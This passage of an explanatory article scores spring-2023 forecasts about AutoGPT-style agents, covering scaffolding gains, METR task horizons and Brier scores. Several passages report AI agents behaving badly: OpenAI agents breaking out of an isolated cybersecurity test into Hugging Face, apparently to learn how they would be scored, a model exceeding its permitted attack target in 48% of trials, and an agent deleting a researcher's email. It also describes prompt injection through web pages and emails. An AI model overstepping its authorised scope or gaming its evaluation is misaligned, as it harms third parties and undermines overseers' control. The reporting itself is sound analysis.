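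In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. The setting hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with the setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at the maximum. The article also corrects a widely reported comparison, which had appeared in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

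This is a larger gain from scaffolding than anyone had demonstrated with GPT-4 on hard tasks, and an elicitation jump by almost any standard. It supports the 2023 claim that an agent's memory could be decisive. It gives less support to the idea that a loop can supply abilities a model lacks, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the adapter mostly stops the scaffold from removing reasoning the model already relies on. With the same two features, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, well below Astra's score on the private ones, although the two sets are not strictly comparable.

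### AutoGPT after 2023

AutoGPT did not benefit much from the change. Most people had abandoned it and BabyAGI by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI. Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, had raised $12 million that October, and it later built a rather different product under the old name. On the AutoGPT Platform, a user assembles an agent in a visual editor by connecting blocks that each do one job, such as fetching a web page, calling a language model or sending a message. The finished workflow can run on a schedule or when a certain event occurs. The original program remains in the same GitHub project as "AutoGPT Classic", which the company no longer supports.

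In this design, much as in Agentless, a person decides most of the steps in advance and the model fills in the parts that need language or judgement. That was a sensible response to the failures of 2023, but it also meant that when models became good enough to choose their own steps, people mostly used newer programs to let them do so.

### What still needs a person

The best agents of late 2026 can finish many tasks that take a skilled person hours, if the task is clear and a program can check the result. Most jobs don't meet those conditions. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and it compares its long-horizon agents to a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. When METR's researchers judged agents' work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone, performance dropped substantially. Code that passes its tests may still be unfit to use. At a 50% success rate,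 somebody also has to find the failures, and checking a day-long task can take a long time.

People now also have to watch agents because a capable one may get around an obstacle in a way nobody authorised, which was rarely a problem with GPT-4. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what was supposed to be an isolated cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

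OpenAI afterwards built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra and cover one kind of overreach that its engineers already knew to look for. They are a reason to expect fewer incidents of that kind, but not to leave an agent unsupervised on a company's computers. AutoGPT's developers had advised users to run it on an isolated machine, at a time when the likeliest damage was a large bill from OpenAI.

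## How do the forecasts of spring 2023 score?

AutoGPT's enthusiasts were partly right, since agents could finish some long tasks alone by late 2026. But those who named a date were too early, and those who expected the change to come from a better loop around GPT-4 were wrong about the cause. Other forecasts from the same weeks, some by the same people, have held up well.

Scoring a forecast requires its exact wording, the date it was made, a deadline, a test it could have passed or failed, and the outcome. A forecast is right if the event happened by the deadline, wrong if it did not, and open if the deadline has not passed. It is unscorable if it has no deadline, or no test that two fair-minded people would apply the same way, even if it looks sensible now.

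This section also separates claims about GPT-4 with a better scaffold from claims about later models. A forecast that a few months of programming would make GPT-4 autonomous is not correct just because an agent works well on GPT-5. The section treats forecasts for the year to April 2024 as forecasts about GPT-4, because people who tried to build such agents that year mostly had GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo to work with.

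All the forecasts in the table date from April 2023. Most come from Herd's post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, and Zvi Mowshowitz's essay. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, made his on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts.

| Forecaster | Claim | Model | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd | Bots that think up things and do them fill the internet | GPT-4 | April 2024 | Wrong |
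| Herd | The loop greatly raises the model's effective intelligence | GPT-4 | "Near-future" | Unscorable |
| Palihapitiya | One-person teams with agents rebuild enterprise software | GPT-4 | April 2024 | Wrong |
| Mowshowitz | Agents stay severely limited, without a string of major accomplishments or incidents | GPT-4 | "Short term" (taken as the end of 2023) | Right |
| Mowshowitz | Agents get much better even without a better model | GPT-4 | Two weeks, two months, two years | Probably wrong for the first two, partly right for the third |
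| Mowshowitz | Agents are loose on the internet and nobody can control them or shut them down | GPT-4 | End of 2023 | Wrong |
| A reader of Herd's post | No slightly better scaffold makes GPT-4 catastrophically dangerous | GPT-4 | GPT-4's retirement | Right |
| Mowshowitz | Agents begin to matter economically | GPT-4.5 or similar | That model's arrival, or about April 2024 | Roughly right |
| Mowshowitz | Agents become much more robust | GPT-5 | GPT-5's release (August 2025) | Right |
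| A reader of Herd's post | A model is catastrophically dangerous with a minimal scaffold or not at all | Any later model | None | Unscorable |
| Latent Space | People hand control to agents in stages, as with self-driving cars after 2015 | Later models | About 2033 | Open |
| Constantin | No AI agent threatens humanity's existence in the 2020s | Any model | End of 2029 | Open |

### Two forecasts for April 2024

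Herd expected "an internet full of LLM-bots" within a year, meaning bots that would think up things to do and then do them. By that standard the forecast clearly failed, although language models were writing a lot of spam and product descriptions by April 2024. Most people had given up on AutoGPT by the end of 2023. The best GPT-4 agent in WebArena could complete only about one in seven errands on a website, so few people would pay to keep such an agent running.

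Herd warned his readers that he was unsure of the predictions, that his head was spinning, and that he was short of sleep "from fear and excitement". He gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether "I think" meant 60% or 95%. When he reviewed the post in late 2024, he wrote that progress had been "a bit slower" than he expected. This understated the miss, since his one-year forecast was already more than half a year past its deadline. In the same review he predicted faster progress on agents, because large companies were turning their attention to them. That prediction did much better, as METR's longest time horizon grew more than fivefold between February and November 2025.

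Herd also made the broader claim that loops would very likely raise a model's effective intelligence greatly. There is no agreed way to measure this, and his wording does not settle which evidence should count. A supporter could cite SWE-agent's success with bug reports, while a critic could cite the small gain from METR's year of scaffold work.

Palihapitiya's forecast was bolder. He proposed funding hundreds of one-person teams and telling each to rebuild the entire stack of business software with "a bunch of agents". He added, "I think recursively you'll get to that answer in less than a year." Most listeners would have taken "that answer" to mean the rebuilt software, though it could also mean learning whether the plan works. The forecast was also conditional on funding the teams, which nobody seems to have done in the way he described.

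Still, the forecast would probably have failed even if its condition had been met. In March 2024, a month before the deadline, the makers of Devin presented it as an AI software engineer. It could do some programming tasks and build small applications, but it often failed. SWE-agent, from the same spring, fixed about one in eight reported bugs. Software that runs a company's sales or accounts has to handle thousands of special cases and keep its records intact for years. An agent that usually fails to repair existing code could not help one person replace such software, and money for more teams would not have changed what GPT-4 could do.

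A much smaller version of the idea later came true. James Grugett's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, required an agent to change a website's code from about a paragraph of instructions, with only a few comments from him before he accepted the code. The whole process had to take less than 30 minutes and work fairly reliably. An agent had failed when he tried this the day before, but the question resolved Yes.

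### A long list from one forecaster

Mowshowitz made more forecasts than anyone else in the table, and apologised for leaving out most of the dates. He had trouble telling whether to think in weeks, months or years, and expected to change his mind about much of the list, probably by the end of May. The list is still useful because several of its claims could have proved wrong.

His short-term expectations were accurate. He thought the programs would deserve the word "overhyped" but would be useful for bounded tasks made of steps they were already known to handle. He expected the most successful agents to be less general and less automatic than AutoGPT, with a lot of manual checking. This describes ChemCrow, Voyager, and the visual editor that AutoGPT's company later built fairly well. It is less clear when the period he called "a while" should have ended, since general coding agents had overtaken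 most of the narrow ones by 2025.

Elsewhere in the essay he was more optimistic about scaffolds. He wrote that what existed that day was "much worse than what will exist in two weeks", and that this would be true even without other advances in AI. Of the forecasts in the group, this one is the most purely about scaffolding. Nobody gave the April and June versions of AutoGPT the same test, so the forecast can only be judged indirectly. AutoGPT did badly both in METR's tests of the August version and on GAIA that autumn. If it had improved greatly by June, the April version must have been extraordinarily bad. The forecast looks better at its two-year deadline, at least in programming, where SWE-agent's editor and search commands gave GPT-4 Turbo a real advantage over a plain command line.

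Both forecasts can be true, because a program can improve a great deal and still be severely limited. Anyone who remembers only one of them will misjudge what he expected.

Mowshowitz guessed that important economic effects would start roughly when agents had GPT-4.5 "or similar", or in about a year if such a model took a long time. OpenAI did not release a model called GPT-4.5 until February 2025, so the second date, around April 2024, is the one to test. Paying customers began to get useful work out of loops a few months later, in the second half of 2024. A stricter reader could demand a large effect on company profits or employment and call the forecast premature. But he was right that the change would come from better models, as it did for StackBlitz.

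He was wrong about agents escaping human control. He expected the first ones to be "meaningfully 'set loose' on the internet" by the end of 2023, with no mechanism for anybody to control them or shut them down. An AutoGPT agent needed a paid call to OpenAI for every step, so OpenAI could stop it by closing the account. OpenAI could not have stopped an agent that ran a freely available model on its own server, but the agents that ARC Evals tested that year could not even set up a language model on a rented server. Somebody may have left a small loop running on a forgotten machine, but that would hardly count, since he thought the first escapes would make people paying attention realise that they had no good way to stop the next generation.

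Agents based on GPT-5 were indeed much more robust, with a time horizon about 60 times GPT-4's. This forecast was easier than the others, because almost everyone expected the next generation of models to be better. He also expected them to be "a lot scarier", but that is subjective.

Two other forecasts on Mowshowitz's list have clear results. He warned that prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email gives the agent instructions that its user never intended, would be a major problem. It became one for OpenClaw's users in 2026, though he had set no deadline. In April 2023 researchers from Stanford and Google had published a small virtual town with 25 characters run by language models, and he expected a popular and enjoyable game of this kind within the year, even if the models hardly improved. None seems to have caught on by then. Games should have been one of the easier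 uses for a weak model, because a game character that forgets its plans does far less harm than a forgetful business agent.

His undated forecasts did better than his dated ones, partly because an undated forecast has no deadline to miss. This gives it an unfair advantage in any tally.

### What GPT-4's retirement settles

The reader of Herd's post who found AutoGPT's failure reassuring argued that a slightly better scaffold would not make GPT-4 catastrophically dangerous. The claim had no deadline, but it can be scored now that OpenAI has ended public access to GPT-4. Programmers attached scaffolds to the model for more than three years, and none of them produced a catastrophe.

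The reader deserves only a little credit for forecasting that GPT-4 would not cause a catastrophe, because many enthusiasts would have forecast the same. Most people who found AutoGPT exciting hoped for useful work and did not expect GPT-4 to threaten humanity. The argument would have been more impressive as a forecast about usefulness, but it is less accurate there, since better tools did make GPT-4 Turbo noticeably more useful for repairing software.

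The reader made two claims about later models. One was that each would be catastrophically dangerous with a minimal scaffold or not at all. No model has caused a catastrophe with any scaffold, so the claim remains untested, and evidence from ordinary tasks is mixed. The choice of scaffold hardly affected GPT-5.4's performance on software repairs, but changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Disputes such as whether that change is still "minimal" make the claim impossible to score.

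The other claim was that the whole approach was probably safe if larger models kept failing in the same way when somebody put them in a loop. Later models did not keep failing in the same way. In the failed runs that METR read, o1 rarely got stuck repeating itself as GPT-4 had, and agents on newer models finish tasks that GPT-4 had almost no chance of finishing. So the argument gives no reason to think the models of 2026 are safe. The reader was not wrong, though, because the reader had said what would count against the conclusion and had declined to be "utterly confident" that no later model would take off.

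### Cars in 2015, and the end of the decade

Latent Space thought that agents in 2023 were about where self-driving cars had been around 2015. Engineers describe a car's autonomy in levels, from a driver who does everything to a car that needs no driver. In 2023, software such as email completion made small suggestions while the person stayed in full control. Latent Space expected people to hand over some of that control during the next decade, then the monitoring, and finally the handling of whatever goes wrong. It expected one person to rely on many agents at once only in the decade after that.

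The analogy's timetable can be right or wrong, though the analogy can't, because there is no common scale for comparing an agent with a car. The timetable puts agents in 2023 where cars were in 2015, so agents that kept pace would in late 2026 be where cars were in 2018 or 2019. According to the essay, the company Cruise had about 200 driverless cars on the streets of San Francisco every night in April 2023. Agents would reach the equivalent point in about 2031.

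Programmers have moved faster than this. Someone who leaves a Ralph loop running overnight has handed over the steering and most of the monitoring, and OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents at once in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. People still handle most of the fallback, as OpenClaw's users have found. The forecast was a useful counter to the one-year forecasts, even if it proves too slow. It stays open until about 2033, but so far it looks too slow for programming and about right for tasks where a mistake is hard to undo.

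Latent Space also predicted, without giving dates, that there would be platforms for building agents, fleets of agents, and social networks for AI. The first two certainly exist, and AutoGPT became a platform. But a forecast that something will eventually exist cannot be proven wrong, so these predictions deserve little credit.

Constantin gave a firmer date. She did not expect an AI system capable of threatening humanity's existence in the 2020s, and "likely not in the 2030s", Mowshowitz reports. She no longer stands by her essay, but that doesn't change the score of her original forecast, which stays open for another three years. Even then, it will be hard to settle unless a catastrophe proves her wrong. Without one, some people will say that no AI had the causal understanding and robust goals she thought necessary, and others will say that a capable system existed and behaved well. Mowshowitz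 pointed out at the time that being safe only until the 2030s was not very safe.

### A crowd's forecast and its Brier score

Forecasting websites avoid some of these problems because each question must have a deadline and users answer with probabilities. One such website, Metaculus, combines its users' forecasts into one. Its question *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023) was about agents like AutoGPT. It opened on 3 May and drew 226 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 1%. It resolved No on 5 July.

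The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A lower score is better. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a person who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. For the Metaculus crowd,

B = (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001,

which is almost perfect. Had the answer been Yes, the score would have been 0.98. Herd's one-year forecast shows why the missing probability matters. If he meant 60%, his score is 0.36, and if he meant 95%, it is 0.90.

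The crowd's Brier score of 0.0001 somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it uses the crowd's forecast of 1% when forecasting closed on 30 June, with only hours left for the event to happen. Metaculus also calculates a baseline score averaged over a question's whole life, on which a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points and constant certainty in the right answer earns 100. The crowd earned 81.3, about the same as a constant forecast of 12% would have earned, whereas a constant forecast of 1% would have earned about 98.6. The crowd was therefore probably much less sure in early May than at the end of June. A forecast of 12% would still have had a respectable Brier score of about 0.015.

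### One per cent and ninety per cent

In the same spring, a group of forecasters and AI specialists gave what looks like the opposite answer. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, reports on a two-day meeting that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, which had recently called for a pause in AI development. About 20 people took part, and five or six of them answered a typical question. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that agents would improve themselves by rewriting their own scaffolds if governments did not restrict access to language models through APIs. With restrictions, the chance was 67%. They thought such restrictions had only a 7% chance of arriving by 2027, so their overall probability comes to

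0.93 × 90% + 0.07 × 67% ≈ 88%.

The two groups may not have disagreed, because Metaculus users had to consider only the next eight weeks, while the workshop's forecast for self-improvement had no clear deadline. It is also unclear what "self-improvement" meant. In a weak sense, GPT-4 had already helped to build its own scaffold, since it wrote BabyAGI's code before the workshop met. In a strong sense, self-improvement means that each improved agent makes the next improvement without people choosing the changes. Almost anyone would now answer Yes to the weak version, but the strong version is still disputed, so the 90% cannot be scored.

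Aldred also reports that workshop participants saw a 45% chance that the open-source community would produce an equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027. This had happened by early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1, which anybody can download, outperformed the original GPT-4 on most tests. The forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. It is only one forecast by a handful of people, but they underestimated new models, whereas Herd and Palihapitiya had overestimated what loops around an existing model could do.

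### When did an agent first do real harm?

In May 2023 Metaculus also asked, in *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have* (2023), when somebody would first be reported to have used such an agent to do "significant real-world harm". The median forecast of the 43 users who answered was 5 May 2024. They put a quarter of the probability before 30 November 2023, a quarter after 13 January 2025, and only 4.3% after 30 December 2026. A linked question, Metaculus' *When will agentized-LLMs first cause harm?* (2023), had nearly the same median, 11 May 2024. The users stopped forecasting on 10 June 2023, and the questions are due to resolve on 1 January 2027.

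The result depends on what counts as significant and on whether somebody has to intend the harm. ChaosGPT did nothing worse than post tweets. The OpenClaw agent that deleted a researcher's email in February 2026 did real damage, though only to one person and by mistake. The malicious add-ons for OpenClaw don't fit well either, because outsiders were attacking the agents' users. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was certainly significant, but OpenAI was running a test and did not deliberately use its agents to attack the company. A reader who takes "used" strictly could reject that case too.

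If accidents count, an agent had done significant harm by July 2026 at the latest, more than two years after the crowd's median. Criminals may well have used agents to do serious harm before then, and a well-documented case from 2025 would bring the date closer to the forecast. The crowd gave a 25% chance to dates after 13 January 2025. Any such date would mean the crowd was too early, but not absurdly so, because even a well-calibrated crowd should see a quarter of its questions resolve in the latest 25% of its forecast.

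### Did AutoGPT-style agents "mostly work" by the end of 2024?

On Manifold, users bet play money, and the market price serves as the forecast. The user ahalekelly opened *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* (2024) after the disappointment, so it is not strictly a forecast from spring 2023. ahalekelly's description begins with the statement that AutoGPT and BabyAGI "don't really work". Users were therefore betting on whether a better scaffold or a new model would fix such agents before the end of 2024. In September 2024, the market price implied a 20% chance.

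The creator planned to decide by trying agents and checking whether people commonly used them for work. The typical task was to summarise the state of an industry, with the agent searching the web, reading pages and searching again based on what it found. Another version of the test was whether agents would be worth using instead of the plain model for a significant share of tasks.

After OpenAI and Google had released their first reasoning models, the creator leaned towards resolving the question at 50% or 75%, which Manifold allows. The new models could reason and reflect without going astray, because reinforcement learning had trained them to do what AutoGPT had tried to achieve through prompts, but few people seemed to use such tools outside programming. A trader objected that o1 was not an AutoGPT-style agent, since it thinks for a while and then gives a single answer. The trader said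 that o1 worked better in a loop than older models did, but still lost track of the task and couldn't really evaluate its own work. The trader's team had also tried Devin and found it little better than the models it ran on. Months after the deadline, the market stood at 17% and the question was still unresolved.

For a forecast of 20%, the possible results give very different Brier scores. If the creator chooses 50% or 75%, the score is a weighted average of the scores for Yes and No:

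| Result | Brier score of a 20% forecast |
|---|---|
| No | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.34 |
| 75% | 0.49 |
| Yes | 0.64 |

At any result above 35%, the traders did worse than someone who had said 50%. Whether this was a good forecast therefore depends on one person's opinion of o1. The trader has the better argument on the original wording, which was about agents that carry out complex tasks. The creator has a good case on the task of summarising an industry, because web research agents were arriving around then.

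The trader's forecast does better on stricter tests. *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024) would have resolved Yes if its creator, blindfolded and using only voice commands, could get an agent to open the question's own web page and mark it Yes within 30 minutes. It resolved No. Manifold's *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI be released by an established tech firm* had the same deadline and also resolved No. Only 15 people had bet on it, but only the result matters here.

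### Who left a forecast behind

These forecasts are not a fair sample of what people believed in April 2023, because people remember striking claims on popular podcasts and later check whether they came true. A programmer who installed AutoGPT, watched it repeat the same search for an hour and uninstalled it had in effect made a forecast too, but probably never wrote it down. Mowshowitz noticed at the time that few users were boasting about results, though he allowed that most people would rather use a tool than write about it. Still, people who find a machine that does their work tend to tell others, so the scarcity of such reports was probably the best evidence available that month of how well AutoGPT worked.

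Doubters who did write usually described the programs' current faults without predicting that they would persist to a particular date. "It drifts off course" is an accurate report, but it earns no points because the scoring rule requires a deadline. The rule therefore favours people who enjoy making forecasts, whether optimistic or sceptical, and we cannot tell from the table what share of observers were too optimistic.

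The optimists also made fewer separate mistakes than it seems. Herd's bots, Palihapitiya's software and Mowshowitz's uncontrolled agents all required GPT-4 to finish long tasks without help. GPT-4 could not, so all three forecasts failed for the same reason.

The crowds had a different problem, which was the choice of questions. The two Metaculus questions were about self-improvement and serious harm, because these dramatic events were what worried people. Forecasters need little insight to give a low probability to something extraordinary happening within eight weeks. Whether an AutoGPT user could hand over an hour of ordinary office work by the end of 2023 would have been a much better test of what people expected from the loop.
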